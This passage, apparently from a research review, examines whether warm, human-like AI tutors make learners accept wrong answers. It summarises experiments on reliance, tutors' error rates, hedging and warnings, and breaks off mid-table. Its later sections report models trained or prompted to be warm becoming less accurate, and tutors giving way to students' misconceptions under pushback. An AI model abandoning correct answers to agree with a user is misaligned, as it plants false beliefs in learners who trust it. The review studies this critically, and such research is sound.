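The experiment also did not measure reliance. Participants rated how risky it would be to follow the advice, but did not have to decide whether to follow it.

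### What people do with advice and money

A much larger experiment, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), had 2,400 people in six countries chat with a language model about everyday topics such as food. The researchers gave the most human-like version a name, informal language and variable response times, and instructed it to be warm and empathetic. Afterwards, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real incentives.

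People entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions of the chatbot (*d* = 0.002), and the researchers could rule out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations. The human-like design did lead people to send more messages (*d* = 0.25). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the chatbot seemed more human but no more intelligent or competent.

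This is good evidence that human-likeness doesn't increase every kind of trust in a chatbot, but it tells us less about whether people accept wrong answers. How many points people hand over in a trust game depends mostly on whether they expect goodwill from the other player, and someone can doubt a chatbot's generosity but still believe its answer to a physics question. The average may also hide differences between countries. Human-like design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while one version lowered it in Japan. These results are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

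*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Participants made predictions about income, reoffending and dating, saw the advice of three AI systems, and could then change their predictions. In one version, the systems had human faces, names and a conversational style. This made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. On the income task, for example, people switched to the advice 63% of the time with the human-like advisers and 64% with the plain ones. When people's first answers were right and the advice disagreed, they kept their answers slightly more often with the human-like advisers on two tasks and slightly less often on the third.

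Only 27 to 31 people per task had the human-like advisers, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also reused the plain-adviser group from an earlier study instead of assigning people at random to plain or human-like advisers.

*Rel-A.I* (2024) found that even an opening greeting made people rely more on a model and think it warmer, more human and more competent. Of these impressions, competence best predicted reliance. This fits with the trust game, in which people neither thought the human-like chatbot more competent nor trusted it more. A friendly manner may get wrong answers accepted mainly when it also makes the system seem competent.

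### Doubt, flattery and voice

Human-like wording can also make people more careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a medical search tool expressed doubt either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally. The first-person wording made people agree with the tool less and answer more accurately. The impersonal wording had weaker, non-significant effects.

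Saying "I" therefore does not necessarily increase over-reliance, at least when the chatbot also expresses uncertainty. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, while more specific information about where a system fails looked more promising.

Ingratiating behaviour can also reduce trust and reliance. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) compared ordinary ChatGPT with a sycophantic version that agreed with users even when they were wrong. In the ordinary group, 47 people used the model and followed its answers throughout the task, compared with 29 in the sycophantic group, who also reported less trust afterwards. Sycophancy changes a model's answers as well as its tone, so these users may just have noticed that the answers were bad. Politeness alone would not give them that clue, because a polite chatbot can give the same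 wrong answer as a blunt one.

There is less evidence on voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomised trial that included an emotionally expressive voice and a neutral one, but it studied users' psychological and social wellbeing. The design would also be awkward for studying reliance, because only the instructions for the neutral voice told the model to focus on accurate information.

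### Choosing ChatGPT despite its errors

Some people may knowingly accept the risk of errors because they enjoy talking to a chatbot. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) asked 173 Americans whether they would prefer ChatGPT to Google for finding information because it feels more human and personal, even if it sometimes gives incorrect or misleading information. On a five-point scale, agreement averaged 3.5 among people who used both every day and 2.7 among those who used only Google daily. The daily users of both also trusted ChatGPT more (4.3 against 3.5) and found it more human (4.0 against 3.0).

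These figures cannot show that human-likeness caused people to trust ChatGPT or tolerate its mistakes. People who already trust it may use it more, and using it more may make it seem more human. The researchers leave the direction of causation open. The daily users of both were just as willing to accept errors in exchange for ease of use (3.5), so they may simply have liked ChatGPT.

Their attitude may not be reckless. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne point out that people who use both tools can check one against the other. Agreeing with a general survey statement about errors is also different from seeing a particular wrong answer and believing it.

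### From paid adults to learners

Learners usually know less than the people they learn from, which should make them easier to mislead. The participants in the experiment with warm and neutral chatbots also knew little about their questions, rating their familiarity with the topics at about 2 out of 7. The main difference is that they had little to reason with. Nobody can work out which animal first recognised itself in a mirror, whereas Maya could work out that a ball with no speed and no acceleration would hang in the air for ever. When learners can reason about a subject, they can check a chatbot's answers in a way they can't with trivia, provided they think to do so.

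Knowing a little about a topic may not help people much in spotting a chatbot's wrong answers. In that experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with a wrong answer about it. However, people who said they understood terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" found the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong. This is modest support for teaching learners how chatbots work, though it relies on people's own ratings of their knowledge.

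The financial adviser experiment gives some reason to expect that a human-like tutor would sway beginners more than experts, if the link between human-likeness and trust is causal. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with about 0.25 points more cognitive trust among people who said they knew little about finance, and about 0.17 among those who said they knew a lot. But beginners can be too satisfied even without a special persona. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices who made charts with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction at 3.9 out of 5, although the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws.

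Learners also expect a tutor to be right, especially one that their school has chosen. The trivia participants had several reminders to be suspicious: a web search button next to the chatbot, software recording which pages they opened, and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A learner whose tutor is nearly always right would probably accept more of its errors even without warmth, so warmth could raise that share by less. If warmth doubled the odds of accepting an error, a learner who would otherwise accept half of the errors would accept 67%, but one who would otherwise accept 95% would accept only about 97%. The effect of warmth could therefore be smaller in a classroom even if over-reliance were much more common.

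Differences in age and length of use make the comparison harder still. The trivia participants averaged 46 years old, two-thirds had a degree, and each used the chatbot for one session. A child might use Sam for a whole school year. By then she might have grown fond of it, or have learned from her marked homework what it gets wrong.

Another difference is how easily a learner can check an answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues planted misinformation in a language model's answers and recorded how 77 people worked with it. The participants were recruited from two universities and were 22 years old on average. Some of those who relied on the model most hesitated over an answer, asked the model follow-up questions, and then accepted the misinformation. Similarly, the trivia participants who trusted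 chatbots most were more likely to question the chatbot and less likely to look elsewhere. For Maya, the easiest check is to ask "Are you sure?", but the reply comes from the same model that made the mistake. A warm tutor that welcomes questions might make her more likely to ask and more likely to feel that she has checked. Liu and colleagues did not vary the model's manner, so their experiment cannot show whether warmth has either effect.

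## Experiments with tutors that make mistakes

The most direct evidence on belief accuracy comes from studies in which people were trying to learn and the tutor was sometimes wrong. A learner who accepts a wrong rule in a statistics lesson will probably use it on the next problem too, whereas accepting a wrong answer in a trivia experiment affects only one question. Only a few such studies exist, and most date from 2025 or 2026.

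### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic. Stevens Institute of Technology describes the set-up in its own account, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site much like an online course. They could ask the chatbot as much or as little as they liked and also had an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports.

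Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though they had more help with catching errors than most students doing homework get. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% of the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. The errors seem to have reduced the number of right answers by more than half.

If learners reported 15% of the errors but got at least 25% of the answers right, some of them must have reached the right answer without reporting the error. They may have ignored the chatbot on that point, or doubted it but not bothered to report it.

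Many learners chose poorly which claims to check. Some looked up a claim only if it contradicted what they already knew, which is of little use to people who know little or have the wrong idea. Maya half suspects that a ball that has stopped can't be accelerating, so this rule wouldn't lead her to check Sam's answer of zero. Other learners were new to the topic and assumed that the chatbot knew better.

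Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Accuracy fell most among people who knew less statistics and among women. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability (self-efficacy). Tiffany Li suggests not using such chatbots when students are first learning a concept, and introducing them only later, when students are revising for a test.

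Li and colleagues call their setting quasi-experimental, so the learners who encountered errors may have differed from the start from those who did not. Struggling learners, for example, might have asked the chatbot more questions and so seen more of its mistakes. Statistical adjustment can remove only measured differences. Still, an unmeasured difference would have to be enormous to halve scores by itself, so it is reasonable to conclude that the errors did serious harm. The exact size of the harm is less certain, and the differences between groups of learners are less certain still because they rest on fewer people.

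Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often. This could be because trust makes people careless or because catching errors makes them distrustful.

### When wrong feedback still teaches

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference in July 2025, reports a result that seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four versions of a mathematics tutoring system. The first gave accurate feedback written by a language model. In the second, half of the feedback contained errors, and in the third, all of it did. The fourth gave no feedback. Learners worked through twelve problems and answered the same test questions before and after each lesson.

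Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly, as did those whose feedback was always right, and both groups improved more than learners who got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was half wrong showed no significant gain.

Steinbach and colleagues think that learners with the always-wrong tutor noticed that something was off and worked harder to sort it out. The other measures fit this explanation. That group spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion than the group without feedback, and learners rated feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. (The published summary contradicts itself on whether learners found the wrong feedback useful, so that result is best ignored.)

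Differences in design could explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Learners soon notice when a tutor is wrong every time, and they can then treat its feedback as a puzzle to solve. Li's chatbot made particular errors among otherwise sound replies, so learners had much less reason to be suspicious. Steinbach and colleagues also compared bad feedback with no feedback, which is easier to beat than the error-free chatbot that Li and colleagues used as their comparison. Finally, Li's scores come from the problems that the errors affected, while Steinbach's come from a test taken after the lesson.

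The half-wrong group is the most relevant to real products, since no school would buy a tutor that is always wrong, but it is also the hardest to interpret. With about 63 learners per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of at least half a standard deviation, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. The failure to find a gain doesn't prove that occasional errors are worse than constant ones, but it does mean that this experiment isn't evidence that a tutor's mistakes are harmless.

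### Following an answer and judging one

How many errors learners catch depends heavily on the task. In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026), 432 students in computing courses at the University of Florida were asked what 14 short pieces of Python code would print. A chatbot suggested an answer for each and explained its reasoning, but six of its answers were deliberately wrong. Students followed 86% of the wrong suggestions and rejected 2.4% of the right ones.

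Pitts and colleagues combine these figures into a measure of appropriate reliance, the share of all suggestions that a student handled properly. Eight of the 14 suggestions were right, so a student who accepted every one without reading the code would have scored 57.1%. Students averaged 61.8%, so their own judgement added less than five percentage points.

Students who reported more trust did worse here too. Trust correlated with appropriate reliance at −0.42, and students mishandled about half a problem more, out of 14, for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. They almost never rejected a correct suggestion, so nearly all of these extra errors must have come from accepting wrong ones. But students rated their trust only after the task, so catching the tutor's errors may have lowered it.

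Students' self-rated programming knowledge did not reliably predict how well they handled the chatbot's suggestions. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025), a pilot with 50 students and the same design, had found that students handled the suggestions better if they rated their programming knowledge higher, were more confident in it, or enjoyed thinking about problems (correlations of 0.33 to 0.37). In the study of 432 students, all three correlations were within 0.04 of zero, while the link with trust remained. Self-rated understanding of AI made no difference on average, and was associated with better judgement only among students who trusted the chatbot little.

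Those students were trying to solve problems. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) instead asked 38 engineering students to judge whether each of four physics solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was correct. Two were right and two were wrong. The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions, about one-eleventh of the rate in Florida.

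The two studies differ in subject and sample, so the task may not explain the whole gap. All 38 students had taken or were taking a relevant physics course, and they had volunteered for a survey about AI errors. Still, many students probably can find a mistake when asked to look for one, but don't look when they have a problem to finish. Li's learners fall in between, since the researchers had invited them to report errors but they were also busy learning statistics.

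Constant suspicion can also lead students to reject correct solutions. The engineering students rejected 21% of them. If they were equally strict with a tutor that was right 95% of the time, they would catch between four and five errors in every 100 answers and reject 20 correct ones. Students who checked the answers they doubted would lose only time, but those who ignored them would learn less.

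### Children and a robot that got its sums wrong

*When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, by Helal, Holthaus and colleagues, describes a study with 77 pupils aged about 7 to 11 at an English primary school during UK Robotics Week in 2023. Pepper, a humanoid robot, read out a mathematics question and each child wrote down an answer. Pepper then gave an answer that GPT-3.5 had produced earlier, and the children rated it on a scale of five faces. After a wrong answer, Pepper apologised and read out the correct one. GPT-3.5 made the mistakes on its own, in 13 of its 29 answers or explanations.

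The children recognised 72% of the wrong answers as wrong and 77% of the right ones as right. When they had solved the problem themselves, they recognised 81% of the wrong answers. The counts that Helal and colleagues publish also allow a fuller comparison:

| Child's own answer | Rated Pepper's wrong answers as wrong | Rated Pepper's right answers as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 81% | 4% |
| Wrong | 64% | 44% |

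Children who had got the question wrong still objected to most of Pepper's wrong answers, but they objected to nearly half of its right ones too. They were probably comparing Pepper's answer with their own and marking any difference as a mistake. This method works very well for children who can do the sum but is not much better than guessing for those who can't.

Several features of the session made the errors easier to catch. About half of Pepper's answers were wrong, and it admitted each mistake at once. The children also had to commit to an answer before hearing Pepper's and then judge every reply. A child alone with a tablet gets none of these prompts. The study shows that a face, a voice and a friendly body don't stop children from contradicting a machine. It can't show whether the children would have contradicted a plain screen more often, because they all had the same robot. Helal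 and colleagues also didn't test what the children believed afterwards.

### How often AI tutors are wrong

In many of these experiments, the tutor was wrong about half the time. Error rates for real tutors vary too widely to summarize in one figure, so the table lists recent rates.

| Source | What the AI did | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Drafted messages to pupils about school mathematics | 0.1% of messages |
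| *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) | Commented on a mock statistics exam | 7.0% of comments |
| Deutsch and Oca | Answered physics questions from screenshots | 24% in mechanics, 43% in electricity and magnetism |
| *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) | Helped children with programs in Scratch, a language made of coloured blocks | Missed a mistake in 31.7% of replies, invented one in 4.1% |
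| *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) | Replied to pupils' mistakes in mathematics, using the open tutoring model SocraticLM | About 50% of replies |

Some of the variation reflects how much the AI had to work out for itself. LearnLM, the model with the lowest error rate, received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. The human tutors who supervised it corrected its manner far more often than its facts, adjusting its tone or persona in about 180 messages. Gemini, Google's general model, had to follow a child's screen. GPT-5.1, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, had to read its physics questions from pictures. It gave the same wrong answer to two of the mechanics questions in all 100 attempts, so asking it again would not have exposed those errors.

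Giving a model the right answers doesn't prevent every error, though. The model that commented on the statistics exam had them and still made 167 errors for 70 students, or more than two per student. Many were one-word slips, but some misdescribed statistical concepts. According to KQED, two researchers at Berkeley in 2024 cut ChatGPT's errors to nearly zero in algebra but only to 13% in statistics. Errors also occur in subjects without numbers. The University of Wollongong describes SmartTest, a tutoring chatbot for a law class, which under identical conditions sometimes gave excellent feedback and sometimes gave wrong or confusing feedback.

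A tutor can also make few errors by saying very little. SocraticLM's replies were factually correct about half the time, partly because it often asked general questions and never addressed the pupil's misconception. In the same comparison, GPT-5 seemed much more accurate but often gave away the full solution. Such a tutor protects pupils from wrong answers but encourages the other kind of over-reliance, in which the tutor does the pupil's work.

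The kind of error may matter more than the number. In the Scratch study, Gemini missed real mistakes far more often than it invented them. The 31.7% figure understates the problem because many replies had no mistake to find. Gemini missed the mistake in 371 of the 555 replies where there was one, or two-thirds. The same uncorrected mistake could count against several replies, so this is not the share of mistakes that children never heard about. In one case, Gemini told a child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they weren't.

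*Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment with an automatic grader that was sometimes wrong. Being told that a wrong answer was right was particularly harmful to students because they found such errors harder to detect. A student whose correct answer is marked wrong has a reason to object, but one whose wrong answer is marked right moves on because the tutor's reply agrees with what she already believes.

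The students least able to catch a tutor's errors may also see more of them. *Where LLMs Fail* (Choi and Smith, 2026), an overview for the Learning Agency, describes a 2025 study in which language models were less likely to give the correct answer when a student had already suggested a wrong one. If so, a tutor's average error rate is lower than the rate a confused student sees. Maya, who starts by wondering whether the answer is zero, may get less reliable answers than a classmate who starts by suggesting 9.8.

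### Hedges, shorter replies and warnings

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the statistics chatbot team, tested two changes to how a chatbot words its replies. One version always expressed uncertainty, and another gave shorter replies. The study was again quasi-experimental.

Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded unsure, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Hedging every reply can only make learners doubt all the answers a little more, without helping them tell which ones are wrong.

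A hypothetical example shows how constant hedging can backfire. Suppose learners accept 95% of a plain tutor's right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, and constant hedging lowers those rates to 80% and 60%. In both cases, learners solve 40% of the problems they work alone after rejecting the tutor's answer. If the tutor is right half the time, hedging barely changes learners' final accuracy, from 51.5% to 52.0%. If the tutor is right 90% of the time, hedging lowers their final accuracy from 87.9% to 80.8%, even though they accept fewer wrong answers.

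Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the signal more credible and keep learners working when they stop using the chatbot. A tutor that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong would be more useful, if its designers could get the model to estimate its chance of error reliably.

Shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic, presumably because a gap between two steps is easier to see when less text surrounds it. But learners whose chatbot gave shorter replies did not consult other sources more often, and a short reply can't help much with a false statement that contains no reasoning to inspect.

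This finding complicates research on personas, because friendly messages are usually longer. If learners miss more of Sam's errors, the cause could be the length of the messages rather than their warmth, and shortening them might solve the problem without making Sam less warm.

Many chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested such a warning on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised simultaneous equations with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some saw a message saying that Maddox could make mistakes, so they should read carefully and think critically. The rest saw a message that only asked them to read carefully. In fact, Maddox made no mistakes, because people had written all its hints in advance.

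Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step on average, 45% more than the 0.75 for the others. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation. The groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time taken. Nagashima and colleagues had planned to measure learning, but many pupils never took the final test because classes were cancelled.

Oddly, pupils who heard that the fox might be wrong asked it for more help. They may have wanted to compare hints, which would be a sensible check. Or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves, as Nagashima and colleagues suggest, in which case it increased their dependence on the tutor. Hint counts can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference might also be due to chance, because *p* was 0.02 and a strict correction for testing three outcomes would require it to be below about 0.017.

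An experiment with a tutor that never makes mistakes also can't show whether a warning helps pupils catch them. Nagashima and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with a tutor that makes mistakes.

### The missing experiment

Almost none of these studies varied the tutor's persona. Steinbach and colleagues varied the accuracy of the feedback, Helal and colleagues used one robot, and all the pupils in Tokyo had the same fox tutor. The 2026 statistics study came closest with its hedging and shorter replies, since wording is a social cue, but neither made the tutor warmer or gave it a character. Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's warmth makes adults more likely to agree with its wrong answers to trivia questions. It is unknown whether warmth has the same effect on people who are studying a subject.

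The closest precedent involves very young children. *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, a student project from the University of Michigan's UROP Symposium, reports that Li and Yow found in 2023 that children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. When both were inaccurate, children aged three to five trusted the human more. A similar effect would be worrying in a tutor, because the human gained extra trust only when inaccurate. But a person and a robot differ much more than a warm tutor and a plain one do, so the finding may not apply to tutor personas.

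An experiment to settle whether a warm persona helps learners overall would randomly assign them to a warm or a plain tutor and also randomise which of the tutor's answers were wrong. It would measure learners' accuracy with each persona, both when the tutor is right and when it is wrong. A designer could use these four figures to work out how reliable a tutor must be before warmth improves overall accuracy. For example, if warmth raised accuracy by 3 percentage points when the tutor was right and lowered it by 8 when it was wrong, the break-even point would be a tutor that is right 8/11 of the time, or about 73%.

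The two tutors would need to state the same facts in replies of the same length, perhaps by adding neutral filler to the plain tutor's replies. Some errors should be false statements and others failures to notice mistakes, since learners seem to handle the two so differently. Only half of the learners should write down an answer before seeing the tutor's. Researchers need those first answers to measure how much learners change their minds, but the Pepper study suggests that learners find it easier to object when they have their own answer, so collecting them could weaken the effect under study.

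Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If learners already accept 86% of wrong answers, as in the Florida study, doubling the odds of acceptance raises the figure only to about 92%. Researchers would need about 490 learners for an 80% chance of detecting that increase, assuming six planted errors per learner and the same spread of scores as in Florida. They would need about 700 with one planted error per learner, which is closer to what a good tutor would produce. An effect of warmth on the acceptance of right answers would also be hard to detect if learners already accept nearly all of them. Harder problems would help, because learners doubt the tutor more often on them.

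Ethics also limits these experiments, because researchers must leave a false belief uncorrected until a later test to find out whether it lasts. Pepper corrected its mistakes immediately, which was right for a class of young children but meant the study couldn't measure whether false beliefs lasted. Adult volunteers could agree to wait a week for the corrections. Researchers could teach children invented material, such as the habits of a fictional animal, where a false belief does no harm, but the children would then have no knowledge of their own to check the tutor's answers against.

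## Tests of whether a warm persona makes the model less accurate

A scripted tutor says the same words whatever face or voice it has, but a language model composes each reply, so making it sound warm may also change the facts it gives. Researchers who study learners try to prevent this. In the trivia experiment on warm and neutral chatbots, for example, the warm chatbot only reworded the neutral one's answers. An ordinary product has no neutral answer to reword. If warmth makes the model less accurate, Maya could pick up more false beliefs from Sam even if Sam's manner did not increase her trust.

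### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o) on the rewrites, continuing each model's training until it tended to write in that style.

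To check that the training had worked, the researchers measured how much more likely each model's replies were to come from a friend or mentor than from a stranger or examiner. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

Each model then answered 500 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if about a relative). Each model also answered 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks agreed well with those of human raters.

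The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the set. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The estimated overall increase was 7.43 points, after adjusting for differences between models and question sets.

The researchers also added remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, such as by saying that nothing seemed to be going right, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points.

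When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher. Sycophancy accounts for only part of that gap, because in the same analysis their error rate was 7.6 points higher even when the user stated no belief. The false belief therefore added about 3.4 points.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports in its summary that warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors. That range is hard to reconcile with an average increase of 7.43 percentage points. The preprint also gives results for each model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each one lost, averaged over the four question sets.

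| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sadness | Sadness and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The headline range seems to describe the worse results. Across every kind of remark the researchers added, only about a third of the model-remark combinations show a loss of 10 points or more, and nearly all of those involve Qwen-32b or Mistral-Small. GPT-4o's losses ranged from about 2 to 8 points.

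The effect of sadness also varies more between models than the average suggests. It greatly widened the gap for Qwen-32b and the two Llama models but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. A designer therefore can't assume that a warm tutor built on another model would do worse with unhappy pupils.

Some of the publicity confused percentages with percentage points. The press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, says that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", while the University of Oxford's news story says 10 to 30 percentage points. If a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, 30% more mistakes would raise its error rate to 26%, while an increase of 30 percentage points would raise it to 50%. In relative terms, the average increase in errors was about 60%.

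Even the smaller losses could matter to learners. In the first section's worked example, a loss of two points was enough to cancel the benefit of a warm persona.

### Four controls

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems). Scores hardly changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.

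The mathematics result is reassuring for tutoring because GSM8K is the test most like homework. Warm GPT-4o solved 86.7% of the GSM8K problems and the original solved 85.9%. But the problems didn't include a pupil's wrong answer or a remark about a bad day, so the result is weak evidence of how a warm model would respond to a pupil's work.

Reply length explains little of the loss in accuracy. Warm replies were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), and shorter replies had slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warmth from 7.43 points to 6.99.

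For a third control, the researchers retrained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a concise, direct and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The cold models ranged from 3 points less accurate than the originals to 13 points more accurate, so training on these conversations doesn't always make a model less accurate. The comparison is imperfect because a direct style might itself help a model commit to an answer. The researchers also used a lower learning rate for the cold GPT-4o than for the warm one, because its training was less stable, and this gave it less opportunity to lose accuracy.

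The fourth control matters most for tutors, because writing a persona into a model's instructions is much cheaper than retraining it. The researchers told the original models to act like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". According to the preprint's averages, Qwen-32b lost 2 to 5 points of accuracy when the user stated no belief and 6 to 12 when the user stated a false one. Llama-70b became more accurate in 15 of the 18 conditions and lost at most 3.7 points in the other three. The published paper reports losses of up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, presumably on single question sets. So a warm prompt can make a model less accurate, but the effect depends heavily on the model.

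### The critics' reply

These controls leave out an obvious comparison with a model retrained on the same conversations in their original tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and 15,870 conversations from the same source.

Both teams measured accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. Shi and colleagues found that training on the unaltered replies lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points across those sets and the three models, while training on warm rewrites lowered it by 5.9, so warmth did not add to the loss. They attribute the loss to a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

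This is a serious challenge, but a mismatch doesn't explain why the cold models kept their accuracy, since they learned from the same kind of conversation. The results may differ because Shi and colleagues used ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may be easier to damage. The unaltered replies also came straight from ChatGPT, whereas the warm and cold ones had been rewritten, so the training sets differed in more than tone. A fairer control would be trained on replies that a model had paraphrased in a neutral tone.

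In their second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. This time warm training lowered accuracy on the same three question sets by less than a point on average. But it lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether a model contradicts its own earlier answers when a prompt pushes it to.

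The models did better on the honesty test when the tone of the training examples suited the task, such as direct for mathematics, firm against false claims and warm for emotional support. Two still lost 8 and 6 points, but the third gained 20. The training set had no neutral version, so the experiment can't separate the effect of warmth from that of the examples. Still, the results suggest that warmth may affect a model's answers to plain questions less than it affects whether the model sticks to them under pressure, which a tutor faces whenever a pupil badly wants to be right.

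Tests that used prompts gave similar results. A prompt asking for constant warmth cut the trivia score of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, from 73% to 62%. The model got its best trivia score with a prompt that asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts, and its mathematics score barely changed. Llama-8b's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65% with the constantly warm prompt, but this is probably a quirk of the test. Ibrahim and colleagues measured 77% for the same model with no warm prompt, so the 39% may only mean that the plain prompt discouraged the model from showing its working.

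It may also be possible to train models to be warm without making them compliant. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that made models both warmer and safer, though their MMLU scores dropped modestly. But the paper concerns harmful requests, and a model that refuses those might still agree with a pupil's incorrect algebra.

The five models Ibrahim and colleagues tested all date from 2024. Shi and colleagues' retest included newer models, but none had more than about 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the leading systems. So we don't know how much accuracy a leading model of late 2026 would lose. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, generally lost the least accuracy, which gives some reason to expect smaller losses in better models.

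### When a student suggests the wrong answer

Models can be sycophantic without a special persona. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each question had one version with no hint and four in which a student mentioned one or two possible answers, for example by asking "Is it...?"

The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, was right 68% of the time without a hint from the student. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. Its accuracy could therefore be about 83% for a student who was already right and only about 53% for one who was wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by about 8 points between helpful and misleading hints.

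The newer model, GPT-4.1, was as accurate as GPT-4o without hints, but it switched to the student's suggestion more often (6.2% of the time, against 4.4%).

A model could reasonably shift somewhat towards the student's answer, because students are right more often than chance, so their guesses are evidence. But a tentative question is weak evidence, and some of the shifts were huge. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano gave the right answer a probability of 64% without a hint and 1% when the student asked about a particular wrong answer.

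Arvin's experiment tested only single exchanges, and the models had to reply with a single letter, so it doesn't show what they would do if they could explain their reasoning. In *The Yes-Bot Problem*, the education researcher Punya Mishra argues that the damage could grow over a conversation as the student and the model both build on the first mistake, and that weaker students are the least likely to notice. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements.

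Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, used longer exchanges and newer models. In each one, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The researchers scored only the last reply. They tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 252 misconceptions in six subjects, with three kinds of pressure:

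| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Cites an advanced context in which the claim might hold | 7.7% | 17.9% |
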